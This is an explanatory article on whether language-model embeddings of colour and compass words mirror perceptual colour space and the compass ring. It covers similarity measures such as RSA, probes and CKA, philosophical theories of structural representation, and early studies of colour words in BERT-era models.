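# Colour and compass direction in language models: does the geometry of embeddings mirror the world?

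## Embeddings, colour spaces and how two structures are compared

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. A text-only model has only text as its inputs, outputs and training data, so nothing in its history resembles seeing a colour or facing north. The model turns each word into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In several models, the points for colour words and direction words form familiar patterns. For example, "red" may lie nearer to "orange" than to "green", and "north" may lie opposite "south". Researchers disagree about how well these patterns match the structure of colours and directions, where the match comes from, and whether it makes the numbers a representation of colour and direction, as theories that tie representation to mirroring would suggest. Part of the disagreement is about which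 numbers to take from the model, which geometry to compare them with, and what to count as a match.

### What "embedding" refers to

An embedding is the list of numbers a model assigns to a word or text. In the literature, the term refers to three different objects, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

Older systems such as fastText learn a fixed word vector, one list of numbers for each word, so "orange" has the same vector whether it means the fruit or the colour.

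Newer models such as BERT or Llama split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has its own list of numbers, called its activation or hidden state, which depends on the surrounding text. "Orange" therefore has one hidden state in "peel an orange" and another in "an orange door", and both change from layer to layer. To specify "the embedding of orange" in such a model, a study has to give both the layer and the context. The six models examined in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) have between 26 and 42 layers, with more than 2,000 numbers per token at each layer. Results can also depend on how a study merges the tokens of a longer description into one list. Loyola and colleagues got consistent results from averaging over the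 tokens and from taking the maximum, but unstable ones from using the last token alone.

Text-embedding models, which search engines use, output a single list of numbers for a whole text. Their developers typically train them to place texts with related meanings close together, whereas in an ordinary language model this closeness is a by-product of predicting words.

With any of these, researchers still have to choose how to measure distance. Euclidean distance is straight-line distance. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it does not depend on their lengths.

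### The geometry of colour and of the compass

RGB describes how a screen produces a colour, as intensities of red, green and blue light, usually from 0 to 255. Distances in RGB are a poor guide to how different two colours look. For instance, pure red, green and blue are all about 361 units apart, though the pairs don't look equally different.

The International Commission on Illumination published CIELAB in 1976 as a colour space designed so that distances would roughly match perceived differences. Its L* coordinate is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, while a* runs from green (negative) to red (positive) and b* from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The three screen primaries are no longer equally far apart in CIELAB. Red and green are about 171 units apart, and green and blue about 259. Screen red and a typical orange are only about 61 units apart. Under controlled conditions,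 a difference of about 2.3 units is just noticeable.

CIELAB distance is an imperfect measure of how different two colours look. It is uneven among the blues, and it works best for small differences, whereas even "red" and "orange" are more than 25 just-noticeable steps apart. Psychologists often assume that beyond some distance, moving two colours further apart doesn't make them look any more different. Some studies of colour words therefore convert CIELAB distances into a similarity that levels off as distance grows.

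The hue circle is a simpler target because it discards lightness and strength of colour and keeps only the angle of the point (a*, b*) around the grey axis. Screen red sits at about 40°, yellow at 103°, green at 136° and blue at 306°, with the purples between blue and red. Wavelengths of light form a line with two ends, so the circle comes from human vision. Some colour words fit it badly. "Grey" has no hue, and "brown", a dark orange, has about the same angle as "orange".

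Direction has two standard descriptions as well. The first is a ring of the eight compass points, where the distance between two points is the number of steps along the shorter way round, from 1 for neighbours to 4 for opposites. The second uses perpendicular axes, with north at (0, 1), east at (1, 0), and northeast, halfway between them in angle, at (0.71, 0.71). The straight-line distances between points one, two, three and four steps apart are 0.77, 1.41, 1.85 and 2. The pairs rank in the same order of distance under both descriptions, but on the axes opposites are also negatives of each other, and northeast points the same way as north plus east, so a model could in principle combine directions by addition.

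Colour and compass direction make good tests because people worked out their geometry long before language models existed, so a researcher can't adjust the target after seeing the embeddings. A closed loop is also a demanding target because a single scale, such as how common a word is or how pleasant its associations are, can't produce one. It could at best arrange the hues in a line, which would put the two end hues furthest apart, although they are neighbours on the circle. One weakness of the compass test is that "northeast" contains both "north" and "east", so a model that builds words from pieces could get part of the ring right from spelling alone.

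### Degrees of correspondence

A structural correspondence is a mapping between two sets that preserves a pattern of relations, exactly or approximately. Suppose f maps each colour to the embedding of its name. For f to preserve a relation exactly, the relation must hold among any given colours if and only if the matching relation holds among their embeddings. If f also pairs each colour with exactly one embedding and each embedding with exactly one colour, it is an isomorphism. Experiments on language models find only approximate correspondences. Researchers also fix f beforehand by matching each colour with its own name, so they can't search all possible pairings for one that fits.

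The strength of a correspondence depends on which relations it preserves. A fairly weak one preserves only the order around a loop, so each direction keeps its proper neighbours on either side. A stronger one preserves the ranking of distances, so that whenever a and b are closer than c and d in the world, their embeddings are closer too. An even stronger one preserves the distances themselves up to a common scale, so that d(f(a), f(b)) = k × d(a, b) for some fixed k, where f(a) is the embedding of a. For evenly spaced points on a ring, each condition implies the weaker ones but not the stronger ones. For example, flattening a ring of directions until east and west are closer together than north and east preserves the order around the loop but changes the ranking of distances.

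The distinction affects the evidence for the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that neural networks, including those trained on images and those trained on text, converge on one shared similarity structure as they grow. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected the usual similarity scores to account for chance agreement and found that most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Items near each other in one network still tended to be near each other in another, but the distances between them did not agree.

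Even a perfect match of distances doesn't determine which point is north. Rotating all eight compass labels by 45° around the ring, or reflecting them so that east and west swap, changes none of the distances between them, and sixteen labellings in total fit equally well. Colour is less symmetrical. For example, the brightest yellows are much lighter than the brightest blues, so few relabellings would preserve every CIELAB distance.

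### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two spaces through their tables of pairwise distances or similarities. It grew out of psychology and neuroscience. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an early use, in which researchers compared human brain scans with recordings from single cells in monkeys. The two kinds of measurement share no units, but each yields a table showing which pictures evoke similar activity, and these tables can be compared. Embeddings and colours can be compared in the same way, and Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used RSA on colour words in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*

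To compare how two spaces arrange the same N items, researchers compute the N(N − 1)/2 pairwise distances in each space and correlate the two lists. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend correlating ranks, because there is seldom reason to expect the two sets of distances to be proportional.

Here is an example with four compass directions and invented model distances. The world distance between two directions is the number of steps between them around a ring, 1 for neighbours and 2 for opposites.

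| Pair | World | Model |
|---|---|---|
| N–E | 1 | 0.9 |
| E–S | 1 | 1.0 |
| S–W | 1 | 0.8 |
| W–N | 1 | 1.1 |
| N–S | 2 | 1.6 |
| E–W | 2 | 0.95 |

Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, takes the distances two at a time and checks whether both columns order them the same way. Six distances make 15 such comparisons. The world distances are equal in 7 of them, and the other 8 each compare a neighbouring pair with an opposite pair. N–S, at 1.6, is larger than all four neighbouring distances, which gives 4 agreements. E–W, at 0.95, is larger than N–E and S–W but smaller than E–S and W–N, which gives 2 agreements and 2 disagreements. In total there are 6 agreements and 2 disagreements, a difference of 4.

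The variant tau-b divides this difference by the square root of (comparisons not tied in the world) × (comparisons not tied in the model), which gives 4/√(8 × 15), or about 0.37. Tau-a divides by all 15 comparisons and gives 0.27. Nili and colleagues prefer tau-a for choosing between a detailed theory and a crude one that predicts many ties, because the other coefficients tend to score the crude one too highly.

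The score of 0.37 should be compared with a ceiling of about 0.73 rather than 1, because a model with six different distances scores only 8/√120 even if it gets all 8 comparisons right. More importantly, a score this high could easily arise by chance. The usual test shuffles the labels and checks how often a wrong labelling does as well. Four directions allow 24 labellings, but the symmetries of the ring reduce them to three distinct arrangements, and one of the wrong ones (east opposite south, west opposite north) also scores 0.37. Two thirds of random labellings therefore do as well as the true one, so this result is no evidence that the embeddings mirror the compass. Eight directions give 2,520 distinct arrangements, enough for a meaningful test.

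Rank-based RSA is unaffected by rotation, scaling, or any stretching that preserves the order of the distances. But it counts every difference between embeddings, including those unrelated to colour or direction. If word frequency or style accounts for most of the variation, a well-ordered hue circle in a few dimensions may barely affect the table of distances. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a similar result: two networks that both computed a difficult function (whether a sum is odd or even) looked less like each other than like a network that computed only simple features.

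A ring gives a clearer example. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) considers four artificial neurons whose preferred directions are 90° apart. Each responds most strongly to its own direction and not at all to directions 90° away. If the preferred directions are exactly north, east, south and west, each of those inputs activates one neuron, so the six distances between the inputs are equal and RSA detects no ring. If the preferred directions are rotated by 45°, each input activates two adjacent neurons. Neighbouring inputs then share an active neuron and opposite inputs share none, so the ranking of distances matches the ring perfectly. In both versions, a linear function recovers the direction exactly. Testing only four directions exaggerates the effect, since adding the intermediate directions would restore some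 of the ranking, but a poor RSA score still doesn't show that information about direction is missing. More generally, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) proves for a simplified class of networks that RSA reflects what a network computes only when other constraints force its similarity table into a unique form.

High scores can also mislead. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that similar inputs tend to get similar activations even in a network with random weights. For words, this is the spelling problem again, since "dark green" and "light green" share a token and so tend to get similar activations even before training.

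### Linear probes and shuffled controls

A linear probe is a linear function fitted to predict a property from embeddings or activations. To predict CIELAB coordinates y from an embedding x, a researcher fits a matrix W and an offset b so that Wx + b is as close as possible to y on the training examples, then tests the probe on held-out examples. Hue is an angle, and 359° and 1° are only 2° apart, so a probe for hue should predict the cosine and sine of the angle instead of the angle itself.

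Probes can find structure that RSA misses because they can use just a small part of the embedding. Stretching doesn't affect them either, so a probe works as well on a squashed ring as on a round one. A successful probe therefore shows that colour coordinates can be recovered from the embeddings, but not whether distances between embeddings resemble distances between colours.

The flexibility has a cost. A probe from 3,584 numbers to three coordinates has more than 10,000 adjustable weights, and with only 18 colour words it can almost always fit its training examples exactly, even if the coordinates are random. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word a random label, kept that label wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe on it. Only memorising could succeed at this control task. Selectivity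 is then

selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task.

A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, identified parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) with 97.2% accuracy and reached 71.2% on the control task, which uses random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so nearly all of its accuracy could have come from memorising. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a low selectivity means that nobody can tell what the probe relied on. It doesn't show that the property is absent.

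Colour studies usually create the control by shuffling the coordinates among the colours. This control detects memorisation when the same words appear in training and testing. But if the test words are new, a probe trained on shuffled coordinates fails whatever its capacity, so selectivity adds little information beyond the held-out score.

Another reason for caution is that selectivity depends partly on the embedding. Hewitt and Liang found slightly lower accuracy at ELMo's second layer than at its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to tell apart in the first layer, and so easier to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects for this reason to the method's assumption that a representation cannot contribute to a random task. The paper's own probing technique scored 74.48% on random labels, although a separate test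 had suggested it was highly selective.

Full shuffling also destroys every regularity, including uninteresting ones that a probe might exploit. For example, the probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when transplanted into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. A colour study could similarly shuffle only among equally light colours, so that words like "pale" and "dark" couldn't produce a high score by themselves.

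### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares two tables of pairwise similarities, but it uses the sizes of the similarities where rank-based RSA uses their order. In the common linear version, each entry is the inner product of two embeddings: multiply their numbers position by position and add up the results. Centring then removes the average from every row and column. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables when each is read as one long list, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. With K and L for the tables and H for the centring step,

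CKA = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) × tr(LHLH)),

where tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The result runs from 0 to 1.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA for comparing neural networks. The CKA score does not change when embeddings are rotated, reflected or uniformly scaled. They chose to keep it sensitive to unequal stretching because they had proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation gives the same score to any embeddings with at least as many independent dimensions as there are items. Colour and compass vocabularies are small and embeddings have many dimensions, so such a measure would be useless here.

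The squashed ring, also an invented example, shows how differently the methods behave. Four directions lie on perpendicular axes, and the east–west axis is halved. A linear probe recovers the original positions exactly, and linear CKA against the true positions is 0.86. RSA gives a tau of 0 because four comparisons agree with the true layout and four disagree. The north–south distance is still longer than the four distances between neighbouring directions, but the east–west distance is now shorter than all four. If the east–west axis is shrunk to zero, east and west fall on the same point and half of the structure is lost, but CKA is still 0.71.

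Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving a single point far from the rest can instead sharply lower the CKA score between two otherwise identical sets of activations. The move may not affect the next layer, so the network's behaviour need not change.

Small samples are probably the more common problem for work on colour words. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) showed that uncorrected CKA between unrelated random data approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of items. For N items with P and Q dimensions, the expected score is roughly the square root of P/(P + N + 1) × Q/(Q + N + 1). With 20 colour words, two unrelated sets of random 1,024-dimensional embeddings would score about 0.98,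 and one such set would score about 0.35 against random three-dimensional "colour coordinates". A debiased version of CKA, which can go below zero, removed this effect in the paper's tests. Corrections can introduce errors of their own. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) describes an estimator whose score can fall arbitrarily low for perfectly aligned representations when a study samples few stimuli and few neurons. This matters more for brain recordings than for language models, where every activation is available.

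Loyola and colleagues, who compare hidden states with CIELAB, checked that shuffled data scored near zero. But scores at the final layer rose when they cut their set of English colour descriptions from several thousand to 122. They use CKA values to compare layers, not as absolute measures of how closely a model's colour geometry matches human perception.

Studies often compute a score at every layer and report the highest, which can mislead because the highest of 40 chance scores will usually be above a typical one. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing between items, repeat the comparison at every layer and keep the maximum. They do this many times, and the maximum from the real data has to exceed what the shuffled data produce.

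## Theories on which a representation mirrors the structure of what it represents

A high score on one of these measures is evidence that two structures match, but not that one represents the other. Philosophers and psychologists were arguing about this difference long before language models existed. Their theories differ mainly in what they require, besides a match, for one structure to represent another.

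### From resemblance to shared relations

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that the relations among mental representations resemble the relations among the things they represent. The internal state for a square should be closer to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a flash of green light, though it need not itself be square. They called this a second-order isomorphism. On an older view, a mental image stands for a thing by resembling it, so the image of a tomato would itself be red and round, but nothing in the brain turns red when someone thinks of a tomato. Shepard and Chipman asked people how similar the shapes of various US states were, sometimes showing the outlines and sometimes giving only the names, and the two sets of judgements agreed closely.

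Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler (1971) then asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. The time they took to answer rose linearly with the angle between the drawings. As Isaac points out in *The Allegory of Isomorphism* (2019), this result does not depend on any theory of what mental images consist of. Similarly, the distances between embeddings can match the distances between colours even if nobody knows what any single number in an embedding stands for.

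### What the theories require

Chris Swoyer (1991) explained structural representation by the reasoning it allows. A map and a city share a structure, so a traveller can compare two routes on the map and conclude which is shorter without walking either. Swoyer called this surrogative reasoning because the traveller reasons about a stand-in for the city. He thought many kinds of representation, including mental ones, allow it.

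Robert Cummins (1996) gave structure a larger role, arguing that the content of a representation is whatever shares its structure. How a system uses the representation determines only its target, the thing the system applies it to on a given occasion. Cummins explains error as a mismatch between content and target. For example, a driver who follows a map of Paris in Berlin has a good representation of Paris but is applying it to Berlin. Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, similarly argues that structure determines what something could represent, while intentions or causes determine what it actually refers to.

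Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004) require the relations among the internal states to be physical, such as distances or connection strengths, and require a system that interprets those states. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, require the correspondence between these states and what they represent to be a cause of the system's success. Nicholas Shea, in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) and later work, requires the system to exploit that correspondence. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, covers most of these views by roughly defining a structural representation as a mechanism that uses a structural correspondence between its internal states and some domain to accomplish a task.

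Theorists also disagree about how far structure alone determines what a representation is about. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Williams borrows two labels from the philosopher Nirshberg. Strong structuralism holds that structural correspondence is the only relation that can give internal states their content. Moderate structuralism allows other factors, such as correlation or causal history, to contribute alongside structure. On a related point, Miłkowski argues in *Madness Rather Than Method* that Gładziejewski should not defend the claim that only structural representations are genuine.

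Williams notes that few theorists of either kind think a correspondence is enough by itself to make something a representation, because correspondences are everywhere.

### Place cells, a map that an animal uses

The standard example of a structural representation comes from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered neurons in the rat's hippocampus, now called place cells, that each fire mainly when the rat is in a particular area of its surroundings.

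The strength of co-activation between place cells corresponds to how close together the places they represent are. Cells for adjacent places tend to excite each other strongly, so activity in one often sets off the other. The cells' physical arrangement does not mirror the layout of the places. Artiga points out that two neighbouring cells are hardly more likely to represent nearby places than two cells picked at random.

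Before a rat runs along a track, its place cells sometimes fire in the same order as they would during the run. Shea supposes that the rat compares several such sequences and chooses the route with the shortest one. A sequence of six cells would then stand for a shorter route than a sequence of nine, because each cell setting off the next counts as one step. If this is right, the rat relies on the relations between cells as well as on each cell's link to its own place. Recordings from rats have shown the sequences, but the idea that rats choose the shortest one is a hypothesis drawn from models of route planning.

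On Shea's account, place cells fit moderate structuralism. A cell stands for a particular corner of the maze because its firing correlates with the animal being there. Its co-activation with other cells represents how close that corner is to the places they stand for.

### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman attacked Bertrand Russell's view that perception tells us only about the structure of the external world. As Isaac explains, Newman's central claim was that we can find any structure we like in any set of objects, as long as the set is the right size.

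We can assign each of eight coins a different compass direction and call two coins "linked" if their directions are neighbours. The eight linked pairs are a relation, since in logic any list of pairs is one. With this relation, the coins are isomorphic to the ring of compass points. We can do the same with the embeddings of any eight words in an untrained model. So if all we know is that some relation among the embeddings mirrors the compass, we know only that there are eight embeddings.

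The philosopher Hilary Putnam later argued similarly that every physical system runs every simple computer program, provided someone divides up its behaviour and labels the pieces afterwards.

Isaac replies that a claim of isomorphism means something only if the relations are settled in advance. Fractions can be paired off one to one with whole numbers, so a mathematician could define a new order on the fractions that matches the order of the whole numbers. This would not show that the two usual orders match, since there is always another fraction between any two fractions but no whole number between 2 and 3. Isaac also wants some reason to expect the correspondence, such as a mechanism that produces it. For example, we have reason to expect the image on the retina to correspond to the scene because we understand how the lens projects light.

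The experiments on language models mostly escape Newman's objection, because researchers choose both the distance measure and the pairing of words with colours or directions in advance. But the model's processing need not depend on the distance they choose. This is true even of cosine distance, although it is a less arbitrary relation than a list of pairs of coins.

### Resemblance runs both ways

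The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected that resemblance is symmetric and representation is not. A portrait and its sitter resemble each other, but the sitter doesn't represent the portrait. Isomorphism is symmetric too, because an isomorphism from A to B can always be reversed. If a ring of embeddings represented the compass simply by being isomorphic to it, the compass would also represent the embeddings. Everything is also isomorphic to itself, but few things represent themselves.

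One possible response to the symmetry problem is to weaken isomorphism to homomorphism, a structure-preserving mapping that may send several things to one. If a model gave "brown" and "orange" the same embedding, there would be a mapping from colours to embeddings that could not be reversed. But this asymmetry would depend on the model's failure to distinguish the two colours. A better model would separate them and restore the symmetry, and it would be strange if improving a model made colours begin to represent its embeddings.

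A more promising approach is to use something other than structure to explain which of two things represents the other. *Scientific representation: Against similarity and isomorphism* accepts that scientists often use similarity and isomorphism as means of representing things, but denies that representation consists in either. On this view, scientists' purposes and intentions are essential to representation. In *A model-theoretic account of representation*, French (2003) answers the broader charge that isomorphism is neither necessary nor sufficient for representation, arguing that some accounts involving isomorphism can accommodate the apparent counterexamples from art and science.

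Nobody intends place cells to stand for anything, so intentions can't explain why the cells represent a maze but the maze doesn't represent the cells, even though each resembles the other. The asymmetry has to come from use, because the rat uses its place cells to find its way around the maze.

The symmetry objection also applies to theories that explain representation in terms of information. As Yetman notes in *Representation in large language models* (2025), if smoke carries information about fire, fire carries exactly as much information about smoke. Yetman also breaks the symmetry by adding conditions on how a system uses the information.

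### One structure, many targets

Even if we know that a structure represents something, the structure may not settle what. The compass shows how much it leaves open.

Sixteen labellings fit a perfect ring of eight embeddings. North can go on any of the eight points, and east on either of the two points two steps from north. Every other direction then has only one possible place, because no two directions have the same pair of distances from north and east. Eight of the labellings are rotations, including the one that leaves everything in place, and eight are reflections.

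Suppose we learn from something outside the structure which point is north. That reduces the sixteen possible labellings to two, the correct one and a mirror image that swaps east with west, northeast with northwest and southeast with southwest. Learning which point is south would not help, since the mirror image leaves south in place, but learning any of the other six would leave only the correct labelling. In general, learning any one point leaves two labellings, and learning a second leaves one unless it is opposite the first.

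Knowing which direction around the ring is clockwise would also rule out the mirror images, leaving the eight rotations. The distances do not contain this information. Neither does the ring's position, because a ring in a space with thousands of dimensions has no front or back.

A further problem is that other domains have the same structure. Eight times of day at three-hour intervals form the same ring as the eight compass directions, with midnight opposite noon, and so do eight evenly spaced hues. The distances alone therefore don't determine whether the embeddings represent directions, times or hues.

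Under strong structuralism, only more structure can reduce the ambiguity about what a representation represents. This removes some of the ambiguity, because an irregular shape such as the full colour space has fewer symmetries than a ring and so can be mapped onto its domain in fewer ways. But another domain could still have the same irregular shape.

Moderate structuralism can use anchors, which are links from some internal states to particular things. Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, recognises that any given system is isomorphic to many others, and proposes that causal history should fix reference while structure determines the rest of the content. On the compass, two well-chosen anchors are enough to fix the other six points.

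Shea makes a similar point with a hypothetical new place cell that never fires in response to any location. The cell could still represent a place because it fires together with other cells, much as an unlabelled dot on a map represents a location by its position relative to labelled towns.

Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020) reject the claim that structural representations have more determinate content than simple indicators, which represent by correlating with something. If two of the eight points get their meaning by correlation, any uncertainty about what they correlate with carries over to the other six.

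For a text-only model, then, much depends on whether patterns of word use can link its representations to things in the world. Researchers can also use the symmetry to test whether a model follows the relations, by rotating every label together, as one experiment on GPT-3 did.

### Exploited correspondence

In the examples of Newman's coins, Goodman's portrait and the relabelled compass, a structural match exists but the system doesn't use it. Theorists usually respond by requiring that the system use the match. In *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, Shea (2013) asked whether the isomorphisms in Ruth Millikan's theory of representation play any substantive explanatory role. A year later he argued that an isomorphism can help to constitute content only if the system uses it, and observed that in many cases the isomorphism is clear but the system does not rely on it.

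For a system to exploit a correspondence, its processing must be sensitive to the relation among its internal states, and the correspondence between that relation and one in the world must help explain the system's success at a task.

#### Causal sensitivity

Shea illustrates sensitivity with the colour of neurons. If the cell bodies of place cells differed slightly in hue, and cells for nearby places happened to have similar hues, the hues would mirror the layout of the maze. But the rat could not use the hues, because other neurons do not respond to them. Neurons do respond to one another's firing, so co-activation can affect what the rat does.

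Shea also requires the sensitivity to be systematic. Later processing should treat the same relation in the same way wherever it occurs, so that one place cell activating another always counts as one step of a route. If the relation comes in degrees, its effects should vary with the degree.

Vervet monkeys' alarm calls fail this condition in one respect. The monkeys have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and respond appropriately to each. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can easily define a relation among the calls that corresponds to height. But a monkey that hears the eagle call reacts without comparing it with the other calls, so the correspondence with height doesn't affect its response.

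Even an obvious map in the brain may go unused. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. One explanation is that cells needing strong connections lie close together because long connections use more energy. Artiga argues that if this is the only reason for the layout, moving some of the cells while keeping their connections would not impair vision. The layout would then mirror the visual field, but the brain would not use that correspondence. Embeddings could likewise form a ring as a by-product of training, without the model using it.

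Comparing two tables of distances is not enough to establish whether embeddings represent the world by mirroring its structure, because the tables don't show what later processing responds to. Mamak and Milkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, conclude that representational similarity analysis (RSA), which makes this kind of comparison, cannot fully characterise a representational mechanism on its own.

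#### Relevance to success

Co-activation among place cells corresponds to many relations in the world. It might, for example, match the order in which a technician painted the walls of the maze. Shea picks out nearness because it matters for reaching food by a short route.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski make this idea more precise with James Woodward's theory of causation. In this theory, X causes Y if, under some background conditions, an intervention that changed only X would change Y. They let X be how similar an internal map is to its target, and Y be how successful the map's user is at a task. In an imagined experiment, a researcher puts a rat in a familiar maze and distorts the co-activation among its place cells by a measured amount. If the rat is exploiting the similarity, its success at finding food should fall in proportion to the distortion.

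The researcher has changed only the rat's brain, so one might object that the brain's structure is the cause and similarity is unnecessary. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply by distinguishing what the rat does from whether it succeeds. Changing the map changes which way the rat turns, but whether the new turn leads to food also depends on the maze. Rebuilding the maze to fit the distorted map would restore the rat's success. Success is therefore stably related to the map's similarity to the maze, not to the map's structure alone.

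They add that more similarity helps only up to a point. A map that copied every detail would be slow to use, and an internal model that fits past data too closely makes worse predictions. Language models could therefore still exploit their correspondences, even though these are only approximate.

Shea also requires the explanation to be direct. If a rat's cells actually tracked smells that happened to be laid out like the corridors, the cells' match with the corridors would help the rat only because they matched the smells. On Shea's account, that match would not make the cells represent the corridors. Similarly, a text-only model's geometry may match colours only because it matches patterns of word use.

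These conditions help answer the earlier objections. A list of coin pairs has no effect on any processing, and a maze has no task that its resemblance to a brain helps it perform. An animal that used the mirror image of the correct compass labelling would turn west when it should turn east, and miss its food. The answer for the compass works only if the task involves something outside the ring. The number of steps between two points is the same under all sixteen labellings, so success at counting steps would not distinguish between them.

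### Doubts about the repair

Several critics think the requirement is still too weak. In many thermostats, a metal strip bends as the room warms and switches the furnace on or off. The strip's possible shapes mirror the possible temperatures in the same order, and the device needs some mapping between the two to work. One of the main reasons for introducing the definition of a structural representation was to rule out simple detectors of this kind, but Alex Morgan, Nirshberg and Shapiro, and Facchin argue that they meet it.

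Gładziejewski and Miłkowski respond by imagining a thermostat altered so that its strip's shape at 33°C is closer to its shape at 17°C than to its shape at 34°C. The relations between shapes no longer mirror the relations between temperatures, but the thermostat works as before if each shape still switches the furnace correctly. A map with its distances scrambled in this way would be useless for planning a route. They add that a map, unlike a detector, can guide planning when the thing it represents is absent.

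Artiga thinks both sides are partly right, because "exploit" has several meanings. Detectors qualify if a correspondence only has to help explain how each state occurs at the right time. They often fail a stricter definition, which requires the system to use the relations between states as well as the states themselves. Artiga's test is to weaken the correspondence between relations while keeping each state's own link to the world. If the system then does worse, that is some evidence that it was exploiting the relations.

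A light-sensitive cell in the eye probably fails this test. We could describe its behaviour by listing each firing rate with its corresponding light level and effect. This list would fully explain the cell's success without mentioning how the rates relate to one another.

A language model asked which direction is opposite north could compute a half-turn around a ring of embeddings, or it could retrieve one of eight memorised answers. The embeddings might form a ring in either case. Bending the ring slightly, while keeping the eight points distinguishable, should disrupt the computation but not the retrieval.

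However, a mechanism can pass the test without being much like a map. Bees learn to associate a flower's colour with nectar, and the strength of the association corresponds to a connection between colour and food. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink. Once the paint has gone, bees that learned to associate pink with nectar do worse than bees that learned to associate yellow with nectar from real sunflowers. The correspondence therefore matters to the bees' success, but the mechanism may be just two linked detectors.

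Artiga considers three further requirements:

- Some part of the system must respond to the relation itself, as in Shea's account. One candidate is a group of neurons that detects when the cells for "yellow" and "round" fire in step, which would mark the two properties as belonging to one object.
- The system must perform a variety of mathematical operations on its states. Some insects seem to do this when they compare a remembered view of a feeding site with their current view and move so as to reduce the difference.
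- The system must be able to work offline, as place cells do when they fire in sequence before a run.

Each requirement excludes more of the simple cases. Artiga objects that the added requirements, rather than the structural correspondence, may then be what makes something a representation. Detectors and cognitive maps both depend on structural correspondences, but only the maps are clear cases of representation. What makes them clear cases is therefore more likely to be something detectors lack, such as the ability to deal with absent things. A system can also meet one requirement without meeting others. A body clock, for instance, is a simple detector, but it can run offline, keeping time for days without daylight. For this reason Artiga doubts that "structural representation" names a single natural kind.

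The argument is weaker against moderate structuralism than against the claim that using a correspondence makes something a clear case of representation. Artiga accepts that correspondences help explain success, and sets aside the question of how representations get their content. So structure could still determine what the unanchored points of a compass stand for, even if something else makes the compass a representation.

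Yetman objects to the success condition. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map of Toronto. He therefore requires only that the information in a representation enable robust behaviour related to the thing it represents, whether or not the behaviour succeeds. The example is less convincing for internal maps, because a printed map gets its meaning partly from the people who made it. Still, if a model's answers to compass questions were all wrong by exactly 90°, that pattern would be good evidence that it was using a ring.

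## Colour words in BERT-era models compared with perceptual colour space

Researchers had to find out whether a model's geometry corresponds to colour before they could ask whether the model uses that correspondence. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues tested whether a model places "yellow" nearer to "orange" than to "blue". Earlier work gave little reason to expect that it would. They cite studies in which older word vectors captured what kind of thing a word names, such as an animal, better than perceptual properties such as colour. But those studies tested the properties of objects, for instance whether a model associates bananas with yellow, rather than the similarity between colours. Research on people blind from birth gave some reason for optimism, since it had shown that they understand colour similarity surprisingly well.

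### Eighteen colour words

The colours came from 330 Munsell chips, standard colour samples that researchers use to compare how languages name colours. Lindsey and Brown (2014), in *The color lexicon of American English*, asked 51 American English speakers to name the chips freely, and the speakers used 122 different single words. Abdou and colleagues dropped every word with fewer than 100 uses among the roughly 16,800 answers, such as "seafoam" and "puke". The 18 words left were the eleven basic colour terms, such as "red" and "brown", and seven others, including "turquoise", "maroon" and "lavender". Abdou and colleagues then placed each word in CIELAB by averaging the coordinates of the chips that speakers had given that name.

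The models tested were BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which were released between 2018 and 2020, trained only on text, and are much smaller than current models. BERT was trained to fill in hidden words. RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained for longer on more text, and ELECTRA was trained to detect words that another network had swapped into a sentence.

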